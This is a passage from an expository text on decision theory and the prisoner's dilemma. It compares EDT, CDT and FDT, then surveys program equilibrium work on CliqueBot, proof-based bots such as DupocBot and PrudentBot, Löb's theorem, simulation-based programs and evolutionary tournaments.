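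- 1,000,000(p + δ) − [1,000,000(p − δ) + 1,000] = 2,000,000δ − 1,000

This is positive when δ is above 0.0005. Neal shows where such a shift might come from by supposing that both women belong to a population of embezzlers, an unknown fraction of whom cooperate. Alice's own choice is then further evidence about that fraction. If what she already knows is equivalent to seeing n past cases, half of which ended in cooperation, then δ is 1/(2n + 2).

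| Past cases | Chance Sue cooperates if Alice does | Chance Sue cooperates if Alice defects | Advantage of cooperating under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 45.5% | $89,909 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.5% | $8,901 |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 49.95% | −$1 |
| 10,000 | 50.005% | 49.995% | −$900 |

Under EDT, Alice should therefore cooperate if her evidence is equivalent to fewer than about 1,000 cases. Hardly anyone knows that much about people in their position, so with these prizes someone following EDT would nearly always cooperate.

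Evidential decision theory (EDT) can recommend cooperating even when the other player will probably defect. If Sue has a 20% chance of cooperating when Alice does and a 10% chance when Alice doesn't, Alice's expected payoff is $200,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting. Neal suspects that some followers of EDT would be more willing to cooperate here than to take only one box in Newcomb's problem when that box has an 80% chance of being empty.

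The tickle defence is meant to remove the conflict between EDT and CDT. If the women are alike only in their inclinations, and Alice already knows hers, her decision gives her no further evidence about Sue. Ahmed replies that they might instead share a way of deliberating whose result depends partly on chance. In that case, Alice can't know the result of her deliberation until she decides, so her decision is still evidence about Sue's.

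Neal agrees that EDT and CDT conflict here, but argues that Alice should defect. Sue's choice would be an equally good prediction for any other embezzler of the same type, so it is not a prediction about Alice in particular. Neal compares this to the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose members of one population are paired at random and a fraction q cooperate. Cooperators receive 1,000,000q dollars on average, and defectors receive $1,000 more.

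Cooperators, like one-boxers in the impersonal problem, do better on average only if we combine populations that differ. Alice can't move to a more cooperative population by cooperating. Neal thinks the feeling that she should cooperate is a moral feeling that comes from rejecting the assumption that she doesn't care about Sue at all.

FDT's verdict depends on why the choices are correlated, which Neal's description leaves open. If a shared education merely inclines both women towards the same answer, the correlation is like the one between smoking and the lesion, and FDT recommends defecting. If Sue might instead be carrying out the same reasoning as Alice, and her choice is otherwise independent, the case is like one where a predictor models you only some of the time, and FDT recommends cooperating if the probability of shared reasoning is above 0.001. EDT recommends cooperating if Alice's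 two estimates differ by more than 0.001, whatever the source of the correlation.

### One CDT agent among FDT agents

Dai devised a problem in which an agent doesn't know whether the other player reasons as it does. Two agents follow FDT, or something close to it, and a third follows CDT. All three know this. Two of the three, picked at random, play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing which agent they face.

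With Lewis's payoffs, an FDT agent reasons as follows:

- If FDT agents cooperate, half of its games are against the other FDT agent and pay $1,000,000, and the other half are against the CDT agent and pay nothing. The average is $500,000.
- If FDT agents defect, everyone defects and gets $1,000.

The FDT agents cooperate. The CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000 whenever it plays. The results for every possible group of three are:

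| Group | Average for each FDT agent | Average for each CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three FDT agents | $1,000,000 | – |
| Two FDT agents, one CDT agent | $500,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One FDT agent, two CDT agents | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Three CDT agents | – | $1,000 |

In Dai's original version, you design the third agent after learning that the other two follow a forerunner of FDT and can't change. Your best choice is to submit a CDT agent, whichever theory you follow. An FDT follower who had to play in person, and could rewrite their own reasoning, would have a motive to abandon FDT. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue against CDT because its followers would choose to abandon it. Dai asks how we can know that we are not in the CDT agent's position, where we would do better to avoid becoming like the others, but doesn't conclude that FDT is wrong.

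Only one designer can gain by submitting a CDT agent. Replacing the third FDT agent with a CDT agent gains its designer $1,000 and costs each of the other two $500,000. A second designer who did the same would go from $500,000 to $1,000. If all three designers reasoned the same way and submitted CDT agents, they would get $1,000 each. The FDT agents could adopt a policy of defecting whenever the third player follows CDT. This would remove the reason to submit a CDT agent, but if somebody submitted one anyway, the policy would cost each FDT agent $499,000.

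Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a larger version with one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow a decision theory from the "logical" family, which includes FDT. With Lewis's payoffs, each logical agent would average about $990,000, and the CDT agent would average $1,001,000.

One of Yudkowsky's two replies is that a slightly different logical agent, which didn't choose in step with the other 99, would do as well as the CDT agent here and better in Newcomb's problem. So the benefit comes from being different from the other players, not from anything particular to CDT. This is right, but it leaves Dai's designer with the same motive to submit something unlike FDT.

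He also replies that the tournament is unfair, because the logical agent faces opponents who mirror its choice and the CDT agent doesn't. Suppose both agents see a $20 bill in the street, and Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the logical agent's algorithm returns "pick it up". The logical agent leaves the money, while the CDT agent takes it and thinks they both had the same opportunity. The logical agent disagrees, because picking up the bill has a much worse result for it than for the CDT agent.

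Yudkowsky nevertheless concedes that such examples refute the general claim that followers of logical theories get rich in every problem CDT considers fair, and in some others too. He also admits that the tournament seems like a fairly natural situation, unlike the orphanage.

### When players can partly recognise each other

Topper tested how FDT agents fare in a simulated population of 10,000. A third followed FDT, a third always defected, as CDT agents would, and a third always cooperated. The program paired them at random and gave each a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. If both cooperated, they got 7 points each, and if both defected, they got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. After each round of 100 games, high scorers were more likely to reproduce and low scorers were more likely to die.

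With these numbers, an FDT agent cooperates only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. At the start, FDT agents average 6.8 points a game, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents came to dominate the population, even when nine out of ten agents were defectors at the start. In that case, they dominated only because random mutations kept producing more of them. Without mutations, the proportions hardly changed.

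The result depends on how accurate the signal is. FDT still won in the end at about 65% accuracy, but at 60% or below, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. Topper concludes that FDT can never do worse than CDT in this setting. This conclusion doesn't carry over to Dai's problem, which has no signal.

Suppose there isn't one, and a fraction f of a large population follows FDT while everyone else follows CDT. FDT agents average 7f + (1 − f) = 1 + 6f if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, so they cooperate when f is above one half. CDT agents then average 10f + 4(1 − f) = 4 + 6f, which is always 3 points more. The CDT agents would multiply until they made up half the population, at which point the FDT agents would start defecting too.

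Topper's simulation is evidence that FDT agents do well when they can distinguish each other from defectors. It leaves out agents that send the FDT signal but defect, which would do well against FDT agents.

### What the other player's reasoning has to be like

Players with identical minds make the same choice, but they don't necessarily cooperate. Two identical CDT agents both defect. Their similarity leads to cooperation only if they treat it as a reason to cooperate, and a CDT agent doesn't do this unless it thinks it might itself be the other player, as in the simulation argument.

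The other player must also know enough about you. An FDT agent that wrongly believes you follow CDT will defect, because it sees no connection between your choices. If you can foresee this, you should defect too, even though you both follow FDT. Hofstadter's condition that superrational players rely on each other, and on each other's reliance, is meant to rule out this kind of mistake.

How alike the players must be for cooperation to be the better choice depends on the payoffs. Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability r, whichever choice you make. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so EDT recommends cooperating only if r is above 5/7 (about 0.71). With Topper's payoffs, the threshold is 0.75. FDT gives the same thresholds if the match comes entirely from shared reasoning. A likeness that is more than enough for Alice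 and Sue could therefore be far too weak in a game where defecting gains more relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

Doubt about what others will do can prevent cooperation even in a game where nobody gains by exploiting them. Hofstadter describes one such game, invented by Bob Wolf. Twenty former classmates each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will do the same. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 89% likely to hold back.

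Hofstadter would hold back without hesitation, and Wolf would push even if the others were all logicians. You might start with a slight worry that one person will push. But if the others are like you, they probably share it, which makes a push more likely and gives everyone more reason to worry. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks a group of slow thinkers might be more likely to get the $1,000 than a group of sharp logicians.

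## Do programs that read each other's code end up cooperating?

The doubt in Wolf's button game might disappear if the players were programs that could work out what the others would do by reading their code. Suppose two people face the prisoner's dilemma with Lewis's payoffs, but each submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's code and returns either "cooperate" or "defect".

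Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program while the other programmer's stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's choice is a program.

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when people choose acts directly, and it remains an equilibrium when they submit programs. Suppose the other programmer submits DefectBot, which defects regardless of the code it receives. You get at most $1,000 whatever you submit, so you can't do better than submitting DefectBot too.

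Letting programs read each other's code adds other equilibria, and even a causal decision theorist has a reason to want them, because the other program reads yours before it chooses and your choice of program can therefore cause it to cooperate. You don't need to treat the other player's choice as evidence, or as the output of a function you share.

### Comparing the text

The simplest program that uses the other program's code compares it with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting if they differ. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If both programmers submit CliqueBot, each gets $1,000,000. If one switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the one who switched gets at most $1,000. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

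Tennenholtz proves that the same method can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to minimise it. In Lewis's game, that minimum is $1,000. The shared program specifies what each player should do, including the probabilities of any random choices, and how to punish a player who submits a different program.

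The results can be very unequal. Suppose the embezzlers Alice and Sue submit a shared program that makes Alice always cooperate and Sue cooperate 1% of the time. Alice expects $10,000 and Sue expects $1,000,990. Alice still does better by submitting this program, because if she submitted anything else, Sue's program would defect and Alice would get at most $1,000.

CliqueBot is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to decide in advance which ones to include. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work this out itself.

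### Two programs looking for a proof

DupocBot looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The name is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation" (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*). Barasz and colleagues had already studied FairBot, a version with no limit on the proof's length. If the axioms used in the proofs are true, nobody can exploit either program, because each cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

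The limit k matters because a search can fail even when the statement is true. Critch and colleagues note that ten characters are too few to prove even that DefectBot defects, but a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, would be plenty.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. It is hard to see how, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. It seems that a proof would have to be infinitely long, so that both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% of them predicted defection.

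Löb's theorem, which also led an agent to take $5 instead of $10, explains this. By the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate.

1. Suppose S has a proof that is comfortably shorter than k. Each program will then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate.
2. So if S has a proof of this kind, S is true. The system can prove this from the code of the two programs.
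3. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the system can therefore prove S.
4. If k is large enough, both programs find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

Step 3 may seem to produce a proof from nothing. The argument behind it uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians have a standard way of constructing. Call the sentence L, and let it say, "If L has a proof, both programs cooperate." Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument goes as follows:

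1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. The programs find that proof, and both cooperate.
3. We have now shown that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is what L says, so we have proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The proof never has to follow one program's search inside the other's, so the endless chain doesn't arise. It is a finite argument about what the programs will do if such a proof exists. Each step adds length, but Critch proved that the whole argument fits within the limit for every k above some threshold. Critch's proof does not give the threshold's value.

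The two programs can cooperate without having any code in common. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The first program's code guarantees that A is true if B has a proof, and the second's guarantees that B is true if A has a proof. So if "A and B" has a proof, both statements are true, and Löb's theorem again shows that the proof exists. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with first proving that FairBot cooperates with itself. They add that two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or somewhat different axioms.

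Hofstadter's superrational players have to rely on each other's rationality, but a DupocBot needs only a proof about the other program's code. Searching for that proof could take a very long time if the program tries every possible string of characters. Critch and colleagues reply that a programmer could make it try the proof of mutual cooperation first, so that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second.

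### Cooperating by default

CupodBot is DupocBot with cooperation and defection swapped. It cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will defect. CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates, so it sounds friendlier than DupocBot, but two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. If there were a short enough proof that both would defect, both would find it and defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

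Two CupodBots know as much about each other as two DupocBots do and can prove the same things, but each ends up $999,000 poorer because of what it does when it finds a proof. Critch and colleagues draw a practical lesson for institutions. Before revealing its inner workings, an institution that cooperates only because it can't tell what the other will do should adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will cooperate.

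Critch and colleagues guessed that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate if they met, but couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved this for every value of k. The paper's formal system has a symbol for each act, and its axioms treat the two symbols alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

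Swapping the symbols also turns DupocBot and CupodBot into each other. So when they play each other, one cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so CupodBot must be the one that cooperates. With Lewis's payoffs, DupocBot's programmer gets $1,001,000 and CupodBot's programmer gets nothing.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Critch and colleagues had said that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but when k is large, it defects against everything. If it finds a proof of the statement, it defects, and the statement is then true because the program didn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and the agent who took the $5 did so for the same reason.

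A program can avoid this trap by cooperating if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate." Finding the proof makes it cooperate, so the statement can be true only if the other program cooperates too. Two of these programs cooperate with each other when k is large, and each also cooperates with DupocBot.

Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, DupocBot cooperates and gets its programmer $1,000,000, when defecting would have got $1,001,000. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

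PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the second proof. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it fails to find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To prove that this search must fail, PrudentBot has to rule out a proof of that false statement, which Peano arithmetic can't do because it can't prove its own consistency. The problem is harder when every search has a limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that a PrudentBot with limited searches exists, but whether two of them cooperate depends on an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length will fail.

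Duclaux and colleagues wrote all these results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long and covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs. It settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on the question about failed searches, so the team proved what would happen under each possible answer.

### Running the other program

A program could also run the other program and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, neither finishes. Alice's program runs Sue's, which runs Alice's again, and so on, with each run waiting for the result of the next.

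*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses chance to stop the chain. Its grounded program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and does whatever that program does. When two grounded programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.05, the chain has 20 runs on average and about a 0.6% chance of going past 100.

The last run in the chain always cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one after it. So two grounded programs always cooperate, although each has only a 5% chance of cooperating without running the other. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

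Two grounded programs are also an equilibrium, as Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, notes. To check this with Lewis's payoffs, suppose you submit a program that cooperates with probability p against the grounded program. The grounded program will then cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so your expected payoff is:

- 1,000,000(ε + (1 − ε)p) + 1,000(1 − p)

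This rises with p whenever ε is below 0.999, so you do best by always cooperating. The grounded program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so it can lose a little. On average, its programmer gets $950 and DefectBot's programmer gets $51,000.

The grounded program doesn't need to analyze the other program's code, so it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike and works even on code too complicated to prove anything about. It can also cooperate with DupocBot. If DupocBot found a proof that the grounded program would cooperate, DupocBot would cooperate, and the grounded program would then cooperate too, because it is certain to cooperate with any program that always does. As long as k is large enough and the formal system can reason about chance, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

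### What simulation can't sustain

The grounded program may never finish running when there are more than two players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider three players whose programs each try to run both of the others. Every run that doesn't stop immediately starts two more, so the number of runs can grow without limit. If ε is below one half, the probability that they all finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 0.05.

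In their solution, each program decides in advance how many levels of simulation to use. It goes through a list of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and uses one level for each number before that. It then gives the programs it runs a shortened version of the list, so they have fewer levels left. Eventually a program has none left and has to choose without running anything.

If all the programs use the same list of random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold them to. They can even use the list to coordinate their acts. Without a shared list, some equilibria are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces:

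- If all three cooperate, they get 10 pieces each.
- If one tries to run off with the gold and the other two cooperate, the one who ran gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two of them hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does.
- If only one hires a lawyer, this does nothing to stop a pirate who runs.

One pirate could submit a program that runs off with the gold three quarters of the time. The other pirates' programs can discover this by simulation, but they use separate random numbers, so sometimes only one of them hires a lawyer. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the first pirate gets more than 10.6 pieces on average, no matter how the others try to punish it. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs.

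They prove that no other programs could sustain it either if the programs learn about each other only by running each other's code and can't punish anyone by running forever. Tennenholtz's shared program could, because if one pirate used a different program, the other two pirates' programs would detect the different text.

This problem doesn't arise in games where your payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each determined by one player's act. Lewis's game is like this, because the other player's act determines whether you get the million and yours determines whether you get the $1,000. In Lewis's game, simulation can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets more than $1,000. That includes the unequal deal between Alice and Sue.

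A program can sometimes do better by running the other one more than once. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, you can keep $3 or send it to another player. If you send it, it doubles to $6, and the other player either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose your program runs theirs once and sends the money only if that run returns $4. If their program keeps everything a quarter of the time, yours sends the money 75% of the time, and the other player gets an average of $2.25, more than the $2 they would get by always returning $4.

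If your program runs theirs twice and requires both runs to be fair, they earn only about $1.69 by being greedy a quarter of the time, and they do best by always being fair. You can run their program twice safely because a program that is always fair doesn't need to run yours.

### Why reading the code doesn't settle the outcome

Each of these methods can produce cooperation, but only if the other programmer has submitted something suitable. Here are the outcomes for four of the programs when k is large:

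| | DefectBot | CliqueBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| CliqueBot | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect |
| DupocBot | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate | Only CupodBot cooperates |
| CupodBot | Both defect | Both defect | Only CupodBot cooperates | Both defect |

Every program here can read the other's code in full, but only two of the ten pairings lead to mutual cooperation. CliqueBot and DupocBot defect against each other, although each cooperates with a copy of itself. Three pairings are program equilibria: two DefectBots, two CliqueBots and two DupocBots.

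In a program equilibrium, neither programmer would gain by switching programs alone, but that doesn't explain how they came to submit those programs. The programs can read each other, but each programmer has to choose before seeing what the other has submitted. If Alice expects Sue to submit CliqueBot, she should submit an identical copy. If she expects DupocBot, she should submit a program that DupocBot can prove will cooperate. If she expects DefectBot, no program will get her more than $1,000.

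Alice still has a good reason to choose DupocBot over DefectBot. Both earn $1,000 against DefectBot and CliqueBot. DupocBot earns $999,000 more than DefectBot against another DupocBot and $1,000,000 more against CupodBot, but only $1,000 less against CooperateBot. Assuming Sue will submit one of these five programs, Alice should prefer DefectBot only if she thinks CooperateBot is hundreds of times more likely than DupocBot and CupodBot combined.

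But this argument doesn't work for every program Sue might submit. One of the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied cooperates with everything except DupocBot. Against it, Alice would get $1,001,000 by submitting DefectBot and only $1,000 by submitting DupocBot.

Sue might also demand an unequal deal by writing a program that cooperates 1% of the time if Alice's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. DupocBot would find no proof that this program will cooperate, so both programs would defect and each programmer would get $1,000. Alice could have had $10,000 on average by giving in. If both programmers made demands like Sue's, neither would get more than $1,000, much as two players who both write down 9 in the $10 game get nothing. The programmers can know each other's code perfectly and still not know which of the many possible deals to choose.

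### Letting successful programs spread

One way to choose between equilibria is to let programs compete in a large population. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs this way: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that run their opponent against simple test programs before choosing. Two programs that cooperated with each other earned 2 points each, and two that defected earned nothing. A program that defected against a cooperator earned 3 points, and the cooperator lost 1.

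The equilibria fell into three groups. The programs always cooperated in one group and always defected in another. The third contained a single equilibrium in which both programs cooperated 11/18 of the time, or about 61%. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submitted DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures. Programs met at random, and those that scored above average became more common. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In 955, it shared the population with CooperateBot and a program that copied what its opponent would do against CooperateBot.

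A few DupocBots can slowly take over a population made up mostly of DefectBots. A DupocBot scores no worse against a DefectBot than another DefectBot would, and it gains 2 points whenever it meets another DupocBot. Two people who each submit a program only once don't benefit from this process.

The result depends somewhat on which programs are present. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one designed to defect against DupocBot and the other against CupodBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. These figures assume that proofs of failed searches are too long for the programs to find. When the programs could find such proofs, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs cooperated, and the rest were still defecting at the end of a very long simulation.

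### Knowing only part of the other's code

Players usually know much less about each other than this. Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of partial knowledge don't help. Suppose you could replace any program you submit with one that looks the same to the other player but acts however you like. The other program then can't reward you for cooperating or punish you for defecting. If this is true of both players and neither randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, just as it is when neither program can read the other.

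They also tested partial knowledge. Instead of the other program's code, each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes on average, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In one set of experiments, programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in another if their code was similar.

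Each program also had a level of caution. A DupocBot with a caution of 0.8, for example, cooperated only if it gave a combined probability of at least 80% to programs that it could prove would cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and recorded when a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared:

| Caution | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
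|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a caution of 0.8 and confusion based on behaviour, defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. In both sets of experiments, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below it, none did, and nearly all settled on mutual defection, although a few combinations of caution and low transparency produced populations that never settled.

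The thresholds depend on how these particular programs use the information they have. In both sets of experiments, the program that is present always has the highest probability on the list, unless transparency is zero. A program that picked the most likely candidate would therefore always identify the other program correctly, even at a transparency of 0.01. Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the assumption about failed searches. Under the opposite assumption, more cautious programs could sometimes sustain full cooperation at low transparency, lose it as transparency rose, and regain it at still higher transparency.

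Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. DefectBot defects whatever information it is given about the other program, so a programmer who expects to face it gains nothing by submitting a program that would cooperate.
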